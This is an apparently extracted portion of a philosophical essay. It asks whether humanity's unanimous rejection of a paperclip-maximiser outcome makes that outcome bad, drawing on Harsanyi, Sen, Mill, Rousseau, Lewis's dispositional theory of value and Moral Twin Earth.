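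In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves sets out three assumptions behind Harsanyi's aggregation theorem. The first two are that each individual's ranking of gambles and the overall ranking obey the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. The third is that the overall ranking satisfies the strong Pareto principle, for gambles as well as certain outcomes. If all three hold, some weighted sum of the individuals' utilities represents the overall ranking.

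This result is remarkable because the assumptions don't mention addition. It rules out, for instance, an overall ranking that gives extra weight to the utilities of those who have least. But it doesn't determine how much weight each agent gets. In the example, with everyone's scale running from 0 to 10, flourishing scores 10 times the sum of the three people's weights, and the paperclips score 10 times Clippy's weight. If Clippy's weight is bigger than the other three combined, the paperclips rank higher. Greaves accepts the criticism that the theorem on its own supports only this weighted form of utilitarianism. Other versions of the theorem add an axiom of anonymity to get equal weights, but somebody still has to decide when two agents' units are the same size.

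In Harsanyi's other well-known argument, an impartial observer who has an equal chance of being each member of the group chooses an outcome. Here the observer has three chances in four of being a person, which makes flourishing worth 7.5, and one chance in four of being Clippy, which makes the paperclips worth a quarter of Clippy's top score. The two are equal when that score is 30, so the observer faces the same problem and would need to know how being Clippy in a universe of paperclips compares with being a person who flourishes.

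The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark argued that Harsanyi had never shown that utilities derived from gambles measure well-being. Greaves replies that words like "well-being" had no exact quantitative meaning for Harsanyi to get wrong. The argument from unanimity doesn't depend on this dispute, because it concerns what people reject, not how well their lives go. Greaves also states the theorem for a fixed population and reads the individual rankings as rankings of what is better *for* each person. That is hard to apply to a universe with nobody in it. Harsanyi avoided this difficulty by reading the rankings as preferences.

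The theorem assumes the Pareto principle, so anyone who doubts that unanimous rejection makes an outcome worse will doubt that assumption too. When everyone agrees, any set of positive weights gives the same ranking, so the theorem adds nothing to the verdict. It is useful only when people disagree, and the ranking then depends on weights that the theorem can't provide.

### "Worse than" and "bad"

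Even if we accept the Pareto principle, it shows only that one outcome is better or worse than another. If the only alternative to the paperclips were a universe in which everyone is tortured forever, everyone would choose the paperclips, and the principle would rank them higher by the same reasoning that ranked them lower before.

The numbers are also only comparative. Preferences don't fix a zero point any more than they fix a unit, because adding a constant to all of a person's utilities leaves their preferences unchanged. The three people who rated the outcomes 10 and 0 could just as well have rated them 0 and −10, or 1,010 and 1,000. A ranking therefore doesn't determine which outcomes are good and which are bad, so a defender who wants to call an outcome "bad" has to supply a baseline.

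Comparing outcomes with the world as it is now, as most people probably do, makes their badness depend on how lucky we have been. If the world became hellish, the paperclip universe would go from bad to good even though nothing about it had changed.

An empty universe would be a steadier baseline. It also fits a common way of adding up value, in which a universe with no lives scores zero. But the paperclip universe has no lives either, so it also scores zero. It would be neutral, though enormously worse than a flourishing future. People who care only about conscious beings will see little difference in value between paperclips and nothing at all, so by this standard they should not call the paperclips bad.

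The defender could instead ask each person to draw their own line between acceptable and unacceptable outcomes, and say that an outcome is bad if it falls below everyone's line. This needs no comparison between people, and it lets us call an outcome bad. But it uses more than preferences, and I don't see a good account of what the line is. If it marks what a person would refuse whatever the alternative, hardly anything falls below it, as the torture example shows. If it marks what the person thinks is bad, we are explaining badness by opinions about badness. Unanimity would also be harder to get, given how many people told Coleman and colleagues that extinction was neither good nor bad.

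The best baseline is probably what we could otherwise have had. We call a harvest bad when it falls well short of what the field could have produced. The paperclip universe is bad in this sense as long as a much better future is available, and it stops being bad if the only other option is endless torture. That seems acceptable, since people in that position might well call the paperclips a mercy. The standard is vague about which futures count as available and how far short is too far, but "bad" is vague in ordinary use too.

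The defender loses less here than it might seem, because the claim in dispute is itself comparative. *The AGI Optimist's Dilemma* claimed that the universe is no better or worse for having humans in it. The defender can contradict this by showing that the outcome nobody would choose is worse than the futures we could have had, if the Pareto principle can establish that much.

### Preferences, welfare and votes

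Some philosophers and economists think unanimous preference can't establish that one outcome is better than another. Broome (1991), in *Weighing Goods*, calls the Pareto principle untrue and "an ill-begotten hybrid". He would accept a link between what people prefer and what should come about, which is a democratic idea, and a link between what is good for individuals and what is good in general. The Pareto principle combines parts of both by linking what individuals prefer to what is good in general.

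The grounding premise mixes a democratic idea with one about individual good. On the democratic idea, our unanimous rejection means that nobody should bring the paperclip universe about. That is a conclusion about which decisions are legitimate, and somebody could accept it while denying that the outcome is bad. If we start from individual good instead, we have to show that the paperclips are worse for each of us, which is difficult when everyone has died peacefully beforehand.

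Mongin also thinks that the principle gets its appeal from similar principles. He says he prefers to go on smoking, though stopping would be better for him on the whole, so satisfying a preference is different from improving a life. Mere tastes don't have much moral force either. My liking for books doesn't show that society should spend more on libraries, and Mongin sees no reason why a taste should gain that force just because everybody shares it. If he is right, an observer who knows only that everyone rejects the paperclips has no reason to rank them lower, and also needs to know why people reject them.

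### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Mongin's main objection concerns what he calls spurious unanimity, where people agree on a preference but not on the reasons for it. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, illustrate it with a duel between two gentlemen, either of whom can back down. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to no duel and −5 to his own death. If a man's chance of winning is p, fighting is worth it for him only if p − 5(1 − p) > 0, so p must be above 5/6, or about 83%. Each man puts his own chance at 85% or higher, so both prefer to fight.

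The two duelists can't both be right about the odds. If they agreed that the chances were even, each would expect −2 from the duel and both would go home. The Pareto principle still ranks the duel above no duel, because both prefer it. Gilboa and colleagues claim that society can't use this agreement to justify the duel, but not that the duel should not take place. They restrict the principle to choices where everyone assigns the same probabilities to what might happen, and show that society's utilities and its probabilities are then both weighted combinations of the individuals'. Earlier work had found that, with the unrestricted principle, such a combination was generally impossible unless one person dictated part of the result.

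Unanimity can mislead even when nobody has made a mistake. In another of Mongin's examples, two people each draw a ball from an urn that contains many black balls and very few white ones, putting the ball back afterwards. Each sees only their own ball and tells an observer whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Both say odd. Each would say that only after drawing a white ball, because the other person's ball is probably black. So the observer can work out that both balls were white and the total is even, although both people had good reason to think odd was more likely.

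Neither example is much of an objection in the paperclip case. Both depend on people having different beliefs or information, whereas in the paperclip case the outcome's contents are stipulated and everyone rejects it under that description. A vote on a risky project that *might* end in paperclips would be different. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) make the same distinction in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*. They write that trade based on different tastes is commonly thought desirable because "tastes cannot be wrong", while trade based on incompatible beliefs may mean that somebody is mistaken.

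Mongin goes further, and his version does apply to the paperclip case. He imagines a poor country deciding whether to build a bridge to a richer neighbour. Everyone knows that the bridge will destroy the traditional way of life and make the lives of the poor more convenient. Cynics want the old ways gone but regret the convenience, because better-off people will demand a say in politics. Sentimentalists want the convenience but regret losing the old ways. Each group thinks its gain outweighs its loss, so both support the bridge. An observer could coherently agree with the sentimentalists that the old ways are valuable and with the cynics that the convenience is harmful, and would then oppose the bridge. The Pareto principle doesn't explain why that observer is wrong.

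The agreement about paperclips can have the same structure. A kind person may prefer a populated universe because people can be happy in it, though he dislikes their suffering, while a sadist prefers it because people can suffer, though he dislikes their happiness. An observer who shared only their objections, to suffering and to happiness, would welcome a universe that contained neither. The human version of the unanimity premise was plausible partly because it let people reject the paperclips for opposite reasons. If Mongin is right, allowing opposite reasons makes unanimity easier to reach but a weaker basis for ranking the outcomes.

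How much this matters depends on how common such conflicts are, and for most people they are probably rare. One person cares about her children and another about music, and neither sees the other's concern as a drawback. An observer can accept all of these reasons together, and they all count against the paperclips. So the defender can leave out the sadist and appeal to reasons that most of us share or at least don't oppose. But then the outcome is worse because of people's reasons against it, rather than because they are unanimous, as the grounding premise claimed.

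### Prude and Lewd

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, raised a different worry, that the Pareto principle conflicts with even a very modest liberalism. In his example, two people have a single copy of a racy novel. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, and would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

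Suppose a person's own preference should decide whether that person reads a book. Prude would rather nobody read the book than read it himself, so nobody reading it is better than Prude reading it. Lewd would rather read it than have nobody read it, so Lewd reading it is better than nobody reading it. But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, and the Pareto principle ranks those outcomes accordingly. So Prude reading the book is better than Lewd reading it, which is better than nobody reading it, which is better than Prude reading it. This ranking is circular, so we have to give up either the liberal assumption or the Pareto principle.

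*Lewd and Prude* (2009), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, discusses a restatement by the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who thinks the argument is bad. Either way, the result doesn't directly affect the paperclip case, because the conflict arises only when some choices belong to a particular person, and turning the whole universe into paperclips isn't one person's choice to make.

Sen's example still matters indirectly, because a common response to it is to discount nosy preferences, meaning preferences about matters that don't affect the person who has them. If everyone dies peacefully before the machine starts, our objection to the paperclips begins to look rather like a nosy preference, since it concerns a universe where none of us lives. I don't think the comparison is very damaging, because Prude's objection interferes with Lewd and ours interferes with nobody except possibly Clippy.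 Still, a defender who discounts nosy preferences to save the Pareto principle from Sen will have to explain why our preference about the paperclips counts.

### Mill and Rousseau

The inference from what is good for each person to what is good for all is older than social choice theory. In *Utilitarianism*, John Stuart Mill argues that each person's happiness is a good to that person, and that the general happiness is therefore "a good to the aggregate of all persons" (quoted in Greaves). Critics have long accused him of a fallacy of composition, which is to assume that what is true of every part must be true of the whole. Each spectator in a stadium would see better by standing up, but it doesn't follow that they would all see better if they all stood up. Similarly, the fact that each person wants their own happiness doesn't show that anyone wants the happiness of all, and an "aggregate"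 isn't an additional person for whom things can be good.

The best defence is that some properties do pass from parts to wholes. If every stone in a pile has some weight, so does the pile. On this reading, Mill assumes that each person's happiness is a good and that goods add up, and infers that the sum of everyone's happiness is a good too. The inference is respectable given both assumptions, but the passage gives little support for either. Greaves remarks that Mill isn't even explicit that he is adding anything.

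The argument from unanimity has one advantage over Mill's. Mill's people each want their *own* happiness, so he has to combine the different things they want into a single object. In the paperclip case, everyone already rejects the same outcome. Both arguments move from "good to this person" or "rejected by this person" to something that holds of the outcome itself. Mill's wording, though, is more careful than his critics allow. "A good *to* the aggregate" means good relative to a group, and nothing in his argument establishes that it is good in a non-relative sense. The corresponding claim about the paperclips is that they are bad relative to all of us.

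In *The Social Contract*, Jean-Jacques Rousseau distinguishes the will of all, the sum of what individuals want for their private interests, from the general will, which aims at the common interest. Citizens can all vote the same way and still express only the will of all, if each is thinking of their own advantage. The common will requires only that everyone agree, so it could be either the will of all or the general will.

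If I reject the paperclips for the sake of my children, and you reject them for the sake of yours, we have a will of all. We have a general will, roughly, when each of us asks instead what would be good for everyone. Here both questions presumably have the same answer, because a group whose members are all dead has no common interest left. That makes our agreement more respectable than the duellists'. But someone who asks what is in the common interest already assumes that their vote could be mistaken about it. If so, the general will can't be what makes the outcome bad.

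### Whether the principle is a moral claim

Economists sometimes present the Pareto principle as a neutral piece of technique. *Equity and the Pareto Principle* describes people who treated it as a moral mandate that was somehow grounded in the science of economics. According to Crooked Timber's *Economics as a moral science* (2013), Pareto efficiency is the textbook example of a value judgment that economics doesn't sufficiently acknowledge. (An outcome is Pareto efficient if nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse.)

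The principle is a claim about what matters, unless we define "better" as "what everyone prefers", which makes it trivial. Broome and Mongin deny the principle without contradicting themselves, and no observation would show that they are wrong. The principle probably seems neutral because it needs no comparisons between people, but a principle that needs little information can still be a value judgment.

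An anti-realist can't treat the principle that whatever everyone prefers is better as a stance-independent truth, and the same goes for the grounding premise. But an anti-realist can hold the principle as a commitment, and has an argument for it that a realist lacks. A realist can always suppose that everyone has overlooked a moral fact that makes the paperclip universe better. If values depend on attitudes, and every attitude in the group favours flourishing over paperclips, it is hard to see what could make the paperclips better. Mongin's bridge example suggests that taking people's reasons apart and recombining them might, but somebody would need a motive for doing so.

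This is a fairly good argument that the opposite ranking can't be right, but it doesn't show that there is an overall ranking. An error theorist will say that there are only the separate preferences, which all agree, and that nothing more follows from them.

Members of a unanimous group don't need the Pareto principle to rank the paperclips below flourishing, because each of them already does. The principle would make a difference only to an outsider who didn't share their preference but was willing to be guided by them. Mongin's observer is stipulated to be such an outsider, but Clippy isn't willing to be guided by the group, and nothing in the principle gives it a reason to be.

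## Badness as what we are disposed to reject, and what follows if our attitudes change

Some theories of value define badness in terms of our attitudes, so if we would reject the paperclip universe under the right conditions, that is enough to make it bad, without the Pareto principle or any other extra rule. These theories support the grounding premise most directly, but they also make badness depend on attitudes that could change.

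### Subjectivism and relativism

Simple subjectivists hold that calling the paperclip universe bad only reports the speaker's own disapproval. If so, whatever a sincere speaker says about its badness is true, which makes moral truth too easy to achieve. For example, Fred wants box A because he wrongly thinks it holds the diamond. On this view, he would be right to call it the good choice, since he approves of choosing it.

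Simple subjectivism also has trouble with disagreement. If one person says "I'm hungry" and another says "I'm not", they haven't contradicted each other. Similarly, a human who calls the paperclips bad and a Clippy that calls them good would each be correctly reporting their own attitudes, and neither would be denying what the other said. Other people's attitudes don't matter on this view either. If I disapprove of the paperclips, my claim that they are bad is true whether or not eight billion people share my disapproval.

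Relativists tie badness to the standards of a group rather than to those of a single speaker. The relativist Gilbert Harman compared moral claims to claims about motion. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to the train and moving relative to the track, and there is no further fact about whether she is really moving. On this model, the paperclip universe is bad by human standards and good by Clippy's, and there is no further fact about its value. A relativist can still treat Clippy as an enemy and fight it, but has no grounds for calling it mistaken.

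Relativism leaves more room for error than simple subjectivism, because a person can misjudge what their group's standards imply. It also fits the grounding premise, since a group's standards will presumably condemn whatever every member rejects. But a whole group can be as confused as Fred, and if everyone wanted box A, a relativist would need some way to discount attitudes that rest on a mistake.

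### Lewis's definition

David Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, begins with the rough idea that values are what we are disposed to value. In his more careful version, something of the right category is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. A disposition can exist even when nothing has triggered it. Dry sugar is soluble, and Fred can be disposed to reject the paperclip universe although he has never heard of paperclips.

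Lewis calls the theory subjective because it analyses value in terms of our attitudes, but he denies that our beliefs about value are automatically true. We can be wrong about what we would value under ideal conditions, much as we can be wrong about whether we would enjoy living by the sea. The theory reduces facts about value to facts about psychology, so it needs no further moral facts.

Michael Smith explains much of the appeal of such theories in his part of *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989), the symposium that includes Lewis's paper. Three claims seem plausible separately but hard to combine: moral judgments express beliefs; anyone who makes a moral judgment has some motivation to act on it; and motivation requires desire, which no belief about the world can guarantee. A dispositional theory tries to reconcile them by treating the belief as one about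 what we would desire under suitable conditions. Someone who believes they would want the paperclips prevented if they saw clearly what the outcome involved can't easily remain indifferent to it.

Lewis defines only values, but the natural counterpart for badness is that an outcome is bad if and only if we would be disposed, under ideal conditions, to disvalue it. Lewis says his definition raises five questions: what valuing is, what category of things can be values, which conditions are ideal, who "we" are, and whether the equivalence holds necessarily. All five matter in the paperclip case.

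For Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it. López de Sa (2006), in *The Case against Evaluative Realism*, illustrates this with his own smoking. He often desired a cigarette but wanted to be rid of the desire, so he didn't value smoking. On this view, to disvalue the paperclip universe is to want to want it not to happen. A depressed man who feels no wish for humanity to survive, but wishes that he did, still disvalues the paperclip universe. So does a woman who feels a passing urge to start the machine and is horrified by the urge.

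This brings some apparent dissenters back into the consensus, but it can also remove people from it. An anti-natalist might be unable to stop wanting humanity to continue, but regard that wish as a leftover of evolution that he would be better off without. A committed misanthrope presumably endorses her wish for an empty world, so she remains outside the consensus.

*What category of things can be values?* Courage is a property of a person, whereas the paperclip universe is a condition of the whole world. Nolan's *What Would Lewis Do?* discusses two letters from 1991 in which Lewis distinguishes trying to have a property oneself from trying to make one's world have some feature. Lewis thought even a desire about the world could be understood as a desire about oneself, the desire to inhabit a world with that feature.

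This helps with the worry that nobody will be left to object to the paperclips. A world in Lewis's sense includes its whole history, so people alive today would inhabit a world that ends in paperclips, though none of them would see the end. They can want not to inhabit such a world, as someone can want not to belong to a family that dies out.

*Which conditions are ideal?* Lewis's answer is the fullest imaginative acquaintance with the thing that is possible for the people concerned. Fred would have to learn what a paperclip is and then picture a solar system covered in them. He wouldn't need to know every relevant fact. Smith and the philosopher Mark Johnston both resisted this part of the theory, and some critics would add awareness of all the relevant non-evaluative facts. López de Sa is inclined to side with Lewis, because further facts are important for balancing values against one another,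 and we need to know what the values are before we can balance them. (Whether attitudes under ideal conditions deserve more respect than actual ones is a separate dispute.)

If Lewis is right about this, the theory lets us call an outcome bad without first ranking it against an alternative, which the Pareto principle couldn't do. We would choose the paperclips if the only other option were endless torture, but we could still disvalue them.

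It is less clear what full imaginative acquaintance with the paperclip universe would be like. The outcome contains no experiences, so nobody can imagine it from the inside. Pictured from the outside, it is dull rather than terrible. Most people probably reject it because they think of what is missing, which brings back the comparison with a populated universe. Others may be reacting to how the outcome comes about. Someone who pictures a catastrophe full of suffering, as most of Coleman and colleagues' participants did, has imagined the dying more vividly than the universe that follows.

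### Who "we" are

López de Sa takes "we" to mean everyone who is disposed to value the matter at issue exactly as the speaker is. How many people that includes is an open question. Nolan explains that, in the limiting case, someone talking about what is valuable may be speaking only for himself. Lewis described his position as "subjectivism with bells and whistles".

On this reading, Clippy isn't one of us, and we don't need a theory of consciousness or of morally relevant interests to exclude it. Any human who would welcome the paperclips under ideal conditions isn't one of us either, as far as paperclips are concerned. The unanimity premise can't fail, because "we" includes only those who agree.

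On Lewis's theory, the speaker's own disposition is enough to make the paperclip universe bad, without widespread agreement. A single objector in a world of paperclip enthusiasts could call the outcome bad as truly as anybody can today. Likewise, a misanthrope who calls the paperclips good has a "we" as unanimous as ours, even if he is its only member. Agreement determines how many other people the speaker can speak for, and it lets people who are disposed alike discuss what is bad without stopping to ask "for whom?". The grounding premise, however, gives agreement a more important role.

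A defender of the argument from unanimity might prefer to let "we" include everyone. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, warns that this could turn the theory into an error theory. If a value has to produce the same response in everybody, and people's responses differ, nothing is a value. If Clippy counts, the paperclip universe would be neither good nor bad, and neither would a flourishing one. Smith allows for this possibility when he points out that a person can accept a dispositional analysis of moral claims without holding that any of them are true. (In later work he argued that fully rational people's desires would converge, which would avoid the problem.)

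Egan thinks it is no better to split value into value-for-me and value-for-you, because people who seem to disagree would then be discussing different subjects, like the two people reporting on their hunger. He instead treats a value judgment as something that a person accepts about themselves. Two hikers who each think "I am lost" believe the same thing in one sense, although each belief is about a different person. Similarly, to judge that the paperclips are bad is to ascribe to oneself roughly the property of being disposed to disvalue them.

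Everyone who asks whether the paperclips are bad then considers the same thought. Humans accept it and Clippy denies it, and no one can coherently do both, so they have a common subject and a recognisable disagreement. But Clippy is right to deny having the property, because humans have it and Clippy doesn't. This will disappoint anyone who hoped to show that the paperclips are bad, full stop, but it explains the conversation better than simple subjectivism does.

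### Could we all be wrong about it?

Lewis offered the link between value and our dispositions as an analysis, so that nothing could be a value unless we would be disposed to value it. Svavarsdóttir (2020), in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, quotes his defence. When we investigate what has value, we ignore the possibility that values might differ from what we are disposed to value, and Lewis thinks this is because "no such possibility exists". He asks anyone who disagrees to describe in detail how some specific thing could be a value although we are not disposed to value it.

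Svavarsdóttir's first challenge describes a person who cares about having very clean and neat surroundings but doubts that this has great value. She also suggests that theology can supply the detail that Lewis asks for. In the paperclip case, the story might be that a creator with purposes far beyond human imagination made all matter so that it would one day become paperclips, and that this would be a glorious outcome however it looked to us. Someone who believed this would be making an odd claim about the universe, but they don't seem to be misusing the word "glorious".

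She concludes that Lewis hasn't successfully defended the theory as an analysis of the ordinary concept of value, but leaves open that we could adopt it as a reform. A reformer would say that nothing fits everything we ordinarily mean by "bad", and that what we are disposed to disvalue comes close enough for us to use the word for it. How much we would lose depends on how much the ordinary meaning includes. Finlay, in *The Error in the Error Theory*, agrees with error theorists that nothing has absolute authority over everyone, but denies that moral claims need such authority to be true. On his account, moral concepts apply relationally, and we can call something bad without claiming that authority or reforming the concept.

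### If everyone came to want paperclips

Suppose that before the machine starts turning the planets into paperclips, it puts a drug in the water supply. Everyone who drinks it comes to want nothing but paperclips, and no amount of imagination or reflection would change their minds. They help load the smelters and then willingly enter them. If an outcome is bad only because we are disposed to disvalue it, the drug seems to have made the worst possible outcome good.

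Almost nobody would accept that. Giving people the drug looks like a further wrong, done to their minds before their bodies are harmed. Lewis recognised the problem. He says his theory doesn't quite imply that different things would have been values if we had been differently disposed, but admits that it comes "too close for comfort".

The objection is a version of Socrates' question in Plato's *Euthyphro* about whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. Here the question is whether the paperclip universe is bad because we reject it, or whether we reject it because it is bad. Nolan gives an example that illustrates which comes first on a realist view. A soldier is ordered by her captain to climb a hill and plant a flag, and she comes to want to plant it because of the order, which doesn't depend on her desire. If our rejection of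 the paperclips is like her desire, it is a response to their badness, and drugging us would leave that badness unchanged. On the grounding premise, the paperclip universe is bad because we reject it, so it should no longer be bad if we stop rejecting it.

A defender can fairly insist that our rejection isn't arbitrary. We reject the paperclip universe because it has no children, friendship or music. Those facts explain the rejection, and the rejection makes the outcome bad, so the account isn't circular. But the drug doesn't change what the outcome lacks. If those facts were good enough reasons to reject it, the realist will ask why they aren't enough to make it bad without the rejection.

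Some evaluative words fit the grounding premise. In an example López de Sa discusses, our sense of humor changes so completely that *The Simpsons* amuses nobody. We wouldn't then insist that the show was still funny and that everyone was missing the joke. "Tasty" and "fashionable" seem to work the same way. López de Sa calls such properties *flexible*, because whether a thing would have them in an imagined situation depends on how people would respond in that situation.

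López de Sa thinks that goodness is flexible too. His example is a friend's lie to him that he would value under reflective conditions. If he had been stricter about lying, he wouldn't have valued it, and his intuition is that the lie then wouldn't have been good. A realist could often accept that verdict, because a lie may do more harm to someone who minds it more. López de Sa concedes that people quite often report the opposite intuitions about value, and that his considerations don't refute realism. The opposite intuition seems considerably stronger for the paperclips than for a single lie.

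### Fixing the standard

The usual way to avoid the problem is to define badness by our *actual* dispositions. Suppose a school sets its pass mark at this year's average score, 62, and never changes it. If next year's pupils average 40, most of them fail, even though their scores are typical for their year. Similarly, if "bad" means "what we, as we actually are, are disposed to disvalue", the drugged people help to bring about a bad outcome, because our dispositions set the standard and we disvalue that outcome even though they no longer do.

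Philosophers call this rigidification, because an expression is rigid if it picks out the same thing in every situation we might describe. It has two versions, which are easier to see with colour. On one view, to be red is to be disposed to look red to human beings as they actually are. On the other, looking red is only how we identify a property that surfaces have independently of us, such as a way of reflecting light.

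The first version keeps rejection as part of what badness is. The outcome is bad because people like us would disvalue it, even if no people like us were left. The second version uses our rejection to pick out some other property that makes the outcome bad, perhaps the absence of friendship, joy and the rest. Anyone who takes this second view has given up the grounding premise, because our attitudes explain why the word "bad" has the meaning it does, but the outcome would be just as bad without them. López de Sa classes both versions as realist because neither makes value flexible. If realism is defined as stance-independence, the first version is still anti-realist and the second is much harder to classify.

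Yudkowsky's account of "should" is close to the second version. He takes the word to name a fixed standard, not whatever the speaker happens to want. A drug that changed what people wanted wouldn't change what they should do. Clippy could work out what the standard requires, perhaps more accurately than any human. It would know that it should, in our sense of "should", leave the humans alone, but it wouldn't care, so that knowledge wouldn't affect its plans.

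In the 1989 symposium, Smith recounts the philosopher Philippa Foot's example of a requirement that applies even to people who have no interest in it. Etiquette requires people to answer third-person letters in the third person. Someone who answers in the first person has done what he shouldn't, even if following the rule would serve none of his desires, but nobody thinks this makes him irrational. If "should" names a fixed standard, it can be true in the same way that Clippy shouldn't make the paperclips, and Clippy can ignore this without any failure of reasoning.

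The drawback of this solution is that Clippy can do the same with a word of its own. Let "clipbad" mean whatever Clippy, as it actually is, is disposed to disvalue. A universe full of flourishing people is clipbad, and it would still be clipbad if somebody reprogrammed Clippy to love them. The drugged people can likewise fix the word "bad" to their own dispositions. They can then say truly, in their language, that the paperclip universe is good and would have been good even if nobody had drugged them, and they could add that being drugged was lucky.

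So fixing the standard lets us say the right thing about the drug, but it only partly removes the worry that a change in us alone could turn a terrible outcome into a wonderful one. We can now deny this by our standard, but the drugged people can make the matching denial by theirs, and neither denial shows whose standard is better to have.

A defender may not mind this, because everyone who judges anything uses some standard, and to demand one that is correct regardless of anyone's attitudes is to demand moral realism. Parents don't love their children less when they hear that Clippy has a word for the opposite preference. An anti-realist can reasonably take this attitude, but must then concede that Clippy makes no mistake in preferring paperclips and is wrong only if it calls them "good" in our sense.

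López de Sa has a different objection, that fixing the standard breaks the connection between value and motivation. Lewis kept that connection, but heavily qualified it. If something is a value, anyone who is one of us and in ideal conditions will value it. They will also desire it if their desires match the desires they want to have, and they will then pursue it if no other desire outweighs this one and they are rational enough to act on what they want. Clippy isn't one of us, so the connection never applied to it. But the drugged people are what we would have become, and under the fixed standard they can be in ideal conditions and still have no aversion to something bad. López de Sa finds it hard to believe that value could be so completely disconnected from motivation. Others will think this accurately describes the drug's effect, which is to make people stop caring about what matters.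 López de Sa accepts that the disagreement rests on the same intuitions as before.

### Moral Twin Earth

The philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons devised a thought experiment that challenges fixed standards in particular. It adapts an older one by Hilary Putnam, about a planet just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers has a different chemical composition. The inhabitants call the liquid "water". When we learn about the chemistry, we conclude that their word means something different from ours. If they say "water isn't H₂O" and we say "water is H₂O", we are not disagreeing.

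The inhabitants of Moral Twin Earth have words like "good" and "wrong" and use them as we do, to decide how to act and to praise or blame one another. But different properties govern their use of the words. Suppose that our moral terms turned out to track the consequences of actions, and theirs tracked conformity to certain duties. If they say that breaking a promise was wrong although it did a lot of good, and we say that it wasn't wrong, we seem to disagree. We wouldn't conclude, as we did with "water", that their word just has a different meaning.

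If "bad" named whatever property our own dispositions pick out, that conclusion would have been correct. So the example is evidence that moral words don't work this way. It also counts against Lewis's "we" when two speakers have different dispositions, since each would then be talking about their own group. Egan's relativism is meant to solve this problem.

How far this extends to Clippy depends on how Clippy uses the word "clipbad". If the word is only a label that engineers use to predict Clippy's behaviour, there is no more disagreement than there is over water. If Clippy also used it to deliberate, to criticise other machines and to urge them to do better, the word would seem to mean "bad", and Clippy and humanity would seem to disagree about what is bad. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's view would deny this and say that Clippy has no opinion about what should happen that conflicts with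 ours, and is simply doing something else. That is easier to accept about a paperclip machine than about a planet of people who argue, apologise and feel guilty.

The thought experiment is a good argument against the claim that people with different fixed standards merely talk past each other, but it doesn't show that one side has missed a fact. Two people who want different things for their only free evening together can disagree about what to do without either having a false belief, and expressivists understand moral disagreement in the same way. A person can therefore accept Horgan and Timmons's verdict about the twins and still think that badness comes only from attitudes.

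López de Sa uses the thought experiment for nearly the opposite purpose. Instead of a distant planet, he imagines himself with different dispositions, as in the example of the lie, and he takes this case to support the view that value varies with the people. He also cites Holland's *Dispositional theories of value meet moral twin earth* (2001) for the related point that a dispositional theory with a fixed standard preserves the link to motivation no better than a fully objective theory. Such similar cases have been used both to argue against attitude-dependent meanings and to support flexible values, which suggests that intuitions about Twin Earth are not firm enough to decide the matter alone.

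### The missing explanation

Mark Johnston's argument began with colour. We ordinarily think that people are disposed to see ripe tomatoes as red because the tomatoes *are* red. But if being red is just being disposed to look red to people, this amounts to saying that tomatoes are disposed to look red because they are disposed to look red, which explains nothing. So if colours do explain how we are disposed to see things, that definition of red must be wrong.

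Johnston's argument also applies to badness. If we ask why everyone would reject the paperclip universe, someone might answer, "Because it would be bad." But if being bad just is being something we are disposed to reject, this answer repeats the question. The argument thus makes the *Euthyphro* objection more precise, since a defender who explains badness by our rejection can't also explain our rejection by badness.

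López de Sa accepts the reasoning but denies that it harms a flexible account of value. Jokes amuse us for some reason, perhaps because they lead us to expect a connection between ideas that turn out to be unconnected, and we don't need to add that they amuse us because they are funny. He thinks evaluative properties in general are absent from such causal explanations, as they should be if they are flexible. We would likewise explain why we reject the paperclips by citing what the outcome lacks, along with facts about evolution and upbringing, without citing its badness.

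He seems right about the causal explanation. The theory can also keep more of our ordinary talk than it might appear to. "The glass broke because it was fragile" is informative, although fragility is just a disposition to break, because we learn from it that the glass broke easily and not because somebody took a hammer to it. Similarly, from "she was upset because the outcome was bad" we could learn that her reaction was typical of people who picture the outcome properly, and wasn't the result of a bad night's sleep. The theory does have to give up badness as an explanation of why people are disposed to react that way in the first place.

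Johnston's argument is a stronger objection when people are deciding what to want. Someone who wonders whether to care about the far future doesn't usually treat that as a question about her own psychology. Svavarsdóttir describes the puzzle as one about two uses of the concept of value. We appeal to value when we criticise our attitudes, but we find out what has value by understanding a thing clearly and noticing how we respond. If an oracle told someone that she would be disposed to reject the paperclip universe, she could still reasonably ask whether she should be.

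Svavarsdóttir suggests a reply for the dispositional theorist. Perhaps we ask whether something has value partly to go through an exercise of thought and feeling, and not only to get the correct answer. The oracle would then be as unwelcome as someone who names the killer when we are on the first page of a thriller. On this view, a person comes to see that the paperclips are bad by thinking about what would be gone and finding that she can't be indifferent to it, and being told that they are bad is no substitute.

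The exercise would also lead her to refuse the drug. Knowing that she would be content afterwards doesn't comfort her now, because she minds the loss of other people, not her own future disappointment. If somebody offered the drugged people an antidote, they could go through the same exercise with paperclips in mind and refuse it just as firmly.

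## Agreement after reflection

A defender of the argument from unanimity might try to end the stand-off with the drugged people by showing that some ways of thinking about the outcome are better than others, and that everyone who used the better ways would reject the paperclips. This argument depends on idealisation and convergence. Idealisation replaces people's actual attitudes with those they would have if they had better information, reasoning or reflection. Convergence is the claim that different people's idealised attitudes would agree.

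Idealisation might also reduce the number of dissenters. Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* describes several people whose attitudes seem mistaken by their own standards. Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is an unconscious robot. Betty feels passionately about a cause, but would disown the feeling if she knew it came from a wish to impress a friend. Denny is about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano, but would give the money to fight malaria if he vividly imagined the lives it would save. Of the roughly 7% of survey participants who called human extinction good, some may be like Betty and hold the opinion mostly as a pose, and others may be like Denny and have never pictured what they were approving.

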